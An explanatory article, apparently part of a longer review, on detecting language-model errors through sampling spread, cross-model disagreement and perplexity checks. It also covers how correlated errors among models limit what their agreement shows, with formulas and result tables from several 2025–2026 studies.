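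Chatbots' answers are also harder to compare because they are free text, whereas the fine-tuned language models in JUCAL's tests chose from a fixed list of categories. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same thing, while "founded in 1912" and "founded in 1921" look almost identical but contradict each other. Engineers therefore compare answers by meaning. One common method uses another network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the lists match. Another uses a model that estimates whether one answer implies the other. Either method can misjudge a pair of answers, which adds noise to the measured disagreement.

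### Repeated answers from one model

A language model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to its computed probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Engineers often ask a question several times and treat consistent answers as a sign of confidence. The variation among the answers is called the sampling spread. This method needs only one model, but the answers don't come from separate members of an ensemble.

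*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the difference on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. The formula for the variance of an average gives the number of independent estimates that M correlated ones are worth:

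effective number = M / [1 + (M − 1)r]

Thirty answers are worth 1.1 independent estimates if they come from one model and 1.65 if they come from different models. Within each run, the deviations of a model's answers from its average answer to each question were almost uncorrelated. Repeated answers thus scatter independently around the model's mistaken estimate, and averaging more of them only brings the result closer to that estimate.

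Consistent wrong answers are common. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three small models on questions about company finances. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, at 69.9%. It was consistent across all eight repeats on 82% of questions, but 19% of its answers were consistent and wrong. About 23% of its consistent answers were therefore wrong, and these wrong answers made up 63% of its errors. For the other two models, 14% and 5% of answers were consistent and wrong.

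*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that a leading model's highly consistent answers to the GPQA science questions were wrong 48% of the time. Consistency still correlated with correctness, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 across the tests.

### Adding a comparison with other models

In April 2026, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed a score that also compares a model's answers with those of other models. Let S_own be the average similarity between the model's own answers, and S_other the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers. Then

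sampling spread = 1 − S_own
cross-model term = S_own − S_other
total = sampling spread + cross-model term = 1 − S_other

Suppose a model gives 1931 every time it is asked when a bridge opened. S_own is 1, so the sampling spread is zero. If the other models also give 1931, the total is close to zero. If they give various other years, so that S_other is 0.4, the total is 0.6. Because S_own cancels in the sum, the total measures how far the model's answers are from the other models' answers.

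The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on ten tasks. A larger language model judged which answers were correct. They calculated sampling spread from ten answers by one model and the total from two answers by each of the five, so both used ten answers. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on six of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

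| Task | Sampling spread | Cross-model term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

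Total uncertainty had the highest average score on all ten tasks. The cross-model term alone was often worse than sampling spread, which fits the earlier finding that total uncertainty usually ranks errors better than disagreement does. The experiment's main comparison was with one model's sampling spread, not an averaged prediction, so it doesn't overturn the case for mean confidence.

Hamidieh and colleagues examined consistent errors by pooling the tasks and taking the 5% of cases with the lowest sampling spread. In these cases, the cross-model term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference shrank as sampling spread rose. Some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first gave inconsistent answers, so they would have skipped the cases where comparing models was most informative.

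Sampling more answers did not make up for having only one model. In a separate test on TriviaQA, sampling spread from 20 answers by one model had an average AUROC of 0.77, while the total reached 0.89 with one answer from each of five models. Comparing a model with copies of itself with random noise added to the weights also helped less than comparing it with models from other families.

The method works best when a question has one right answer and wrong answers vary. If there are many good answers, as with summaries, models can disagree without any of them being wrong. A strong model can also look unreliable because weaker ones disagree with it. On the mathematics problems, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and the total detected its errors less well than its sampling spread did (0.63 against 0.73). If every model repeats the same misconception, the total is near zero.

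A cheaper method needs no answers from the second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and compute the probability it would have given to each token (a word or part of a word). The score is

surprise = e^(−average of ln p over the answer's tokens)

A second language model can be used to check a first model's answer by measuring its perplexity on that answer, which is higher when it assigns the answer's tokens lower probabilities. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.2, and one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's perplexity detected the first model's errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own predictions.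 But when Qwen-7B checked Llama-3-8B's trivia answers, its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, below the 0.86 for Llama's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana report that comparing generated answers can detect errors better, but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation or more.

### "Wrong Together": simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models to predict survey results before questioning people. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested whether disagreement among models shows which predictions to distrust. The study used 60 questions from existing opinion surveys in 12 countries. Six models from four families, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, repeatedly answered each question as a randomly chosen person from a given country. The study treated the share of times a model chose an option as its prediction of the share of people in that country who would choose it.

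The study covers 2,616 levels and 14,388 contrasts. A level is the share of people in one country who choose an option, and a contrast is the difference in that share between two countries. The ensemble's estimate was the average of the six models' estimates, and disagreement was the average distance between those estimates and the ensemble's.

An estimate counted as valid if its error was at most 10 percentage points. Both the surveys and the simulations have sampling error, so Zerhoudi put a 95% interval around each measured error and sorted the estimates into three groups:

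- **Supported:** the whole interval is within 10 points of zero.
- **Contradicted:** the whole interval is more than 10 points from zero.
- **Unresolved:** the interval crosses the limit, as it does for an error of 7 points give or take 5.

AUROC is the chance that a contradicted estimate has a higher score than a supported one, so it leaves out unresolved estimates. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.87 for contrasts (95% interval 0.85 to 0.90) and 0.71 for levels (0.67 to 0.75). The table compares disagreement with other scores on contrasts.

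| Score | AUROC for contrasts |
|---|---|
| Sampling spread, pooled over the six models | 0.88 |
| Disagreement among the models | 0.87 |
| Change in the estimate when one model is left out | 0.86 |
| Entropy of the combined responses | 0.65 |
| Lead of the most popular response over the next | 0.63 |

Pooled sampling spread did as well as disagreement, so the result does not show that comparing models is uniquely informative. But pooling also requires running all six models. For five of the six, a single model's sampling spread detected its own invalid contrasts with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58, while disagreement scored 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates. Pooled spread was also less dependable, scoring 0.50 to disagreement's 0.72 when Zerhoudi compared countries' average positions on ordered scales instead of the shares choosing each option.

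Entropy did badly because it measures how varied the responses are, not how wrong the estimate is. If a population splits 50–50 on a question and the models predict 50–50, entropy is at its maximum but the estimate is perfect. If they predict that 95% will agree when only 60% do, entropy is low but the estimate is 35 points off. Entropy ranked errors better in Bernardino and Aparicio's simulations because each case there had one right answer, so an evenly split prediction meant a high chance of error. Entropy also gives a single value for all the options in a question, so it can't show which option has the bad estimate.

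### How a shared bias cancels in a difference

Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in another support a policy, and every model overstates support by 15 points in both. The models all estimate 55% and 75%, so disagreement is zero even though both estimates are wrong. The estimated difference between the countries, 20 points, is correct.

Zerhoudi splits each model's error on an option accordingly:

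error = bias shared by all models in all countries + shared error that varies by country + the model's own deviation

About 58% of the variance in errors was common to the models, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country. Subtracting one country's estimate from another's removes the part that is the same everywhere, but not the common error that varies between countries, which was about 21% of the original variance. Cancellation helped, but errors remained large, averaging 16.6 points for differences between countries compared with 19.9 for individual countries' estimates.

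A further test supports the idea of a constant bias. Zerhoudi estimated the bias for each option from human responses in seven countries and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in levels from 19.4 to 12.9 points, whereas subtracting biases from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6. The first correction did not change the disagreement between models, because it moved every model's estimate by the same amount.

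Cancellation explains why disagreement misses many errors in levels, but not why it detects errors in contrasts so well. The models' deviations from the ensemble mean average to zero by definition, so the ensemble's remaining error in a contrast is also shared. Unpopular options may account for part of the result. If almost nobody chooses an option in either country, the models can easily all correctly predict a difference near zero, which makes disagreement, sampling spread and error all small. When Zerhoudi kept only the option that the models chose most often for each question, the AUROC fell to 0.61 for contrasts and 0.35 for levels. That is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because selecting options by the models' answers can also distort the comparison.

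The AUROC also depends on how validity is defined. The intervals used to decide which estimates count as resolved include simulation noise, which is related to both disagreement and sampling spread. When the intervals included only the surveys' sampling error, the AUROC fell to 0.78 for contrasts and 0.63 for levels.

The low-disagreement estimates were not safe to use, despite an AUROC of 0.87. Of the resolved contrasts, 63.7% were invalid. Referring the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement to people would have lowered that to 54.8% of those that remained. Disagreement therefore helped to decide which estimates to check first, but of all the remaining contrasts, only 24% were supported, while 25% were contradicted and 51% were unresolved. The surveys did not report how many people answered each question, so the study approximated their sampling error, which affects how many estimates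 are unresolved.

### How often models make the same mistake

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. On the second leaderboard, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture.

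Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their answers were independent. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 81.3%, of them. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.46. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their chosen answers. Using only multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy across 130 models.

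Tests of newer models support the same conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The table shows the results for 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
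| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Wrong labels in the test could explain some of this, because accurate models all appear to err on a mislabelled pair. Two models with error rates of 8% and an error correlation of 0.56 would both err on about 5% of pairs, so a few wrong labels could make a large difference. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of labels barely affected the correlation, but they report this for the less accurate open-weight models.

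Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. It was right on 90.9% of the cases where all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the rest, so agreement was informative. But the 9.1% error rate on unanimous cases was far above the 0.02% that independence would predict.

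Forecasts seem to be even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But forecasters can share errors without sharing a bias. For example, two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will be off by the same amount on every toss.

Correlations between pairs of models' errors don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. If they miss questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, all three are wrong on question 1. If they miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, all three are never wrong on the same question. In both cases, every pair shares exactly one error, so every pairwise correlation is zero.

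Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same question. This happened on 5.2% of questions from the mathematics set MATH-500, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. The observed rate is based on only 17 questions and has a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. On GPQA questions without answer options, the joint failure rate was 12.7%. The models may have given different wrong answers, so disagreement could still have flagged some of these failures, but no vote among the models could have produced the right answer.

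### Choosing models from different developers

Combining models from different companies often does little to reduce shared errors. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 within the Gemini family. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. However, the mixed panel in the table was less accurate than the three leading models from different companies, despite its higher effective number, because many of its members were much weaker.

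Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may not help much. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both accept a false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations to judge whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted false claims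 fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also propose a check that finds some shared errors without labels. It presents both models with two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. On three data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and the check proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.
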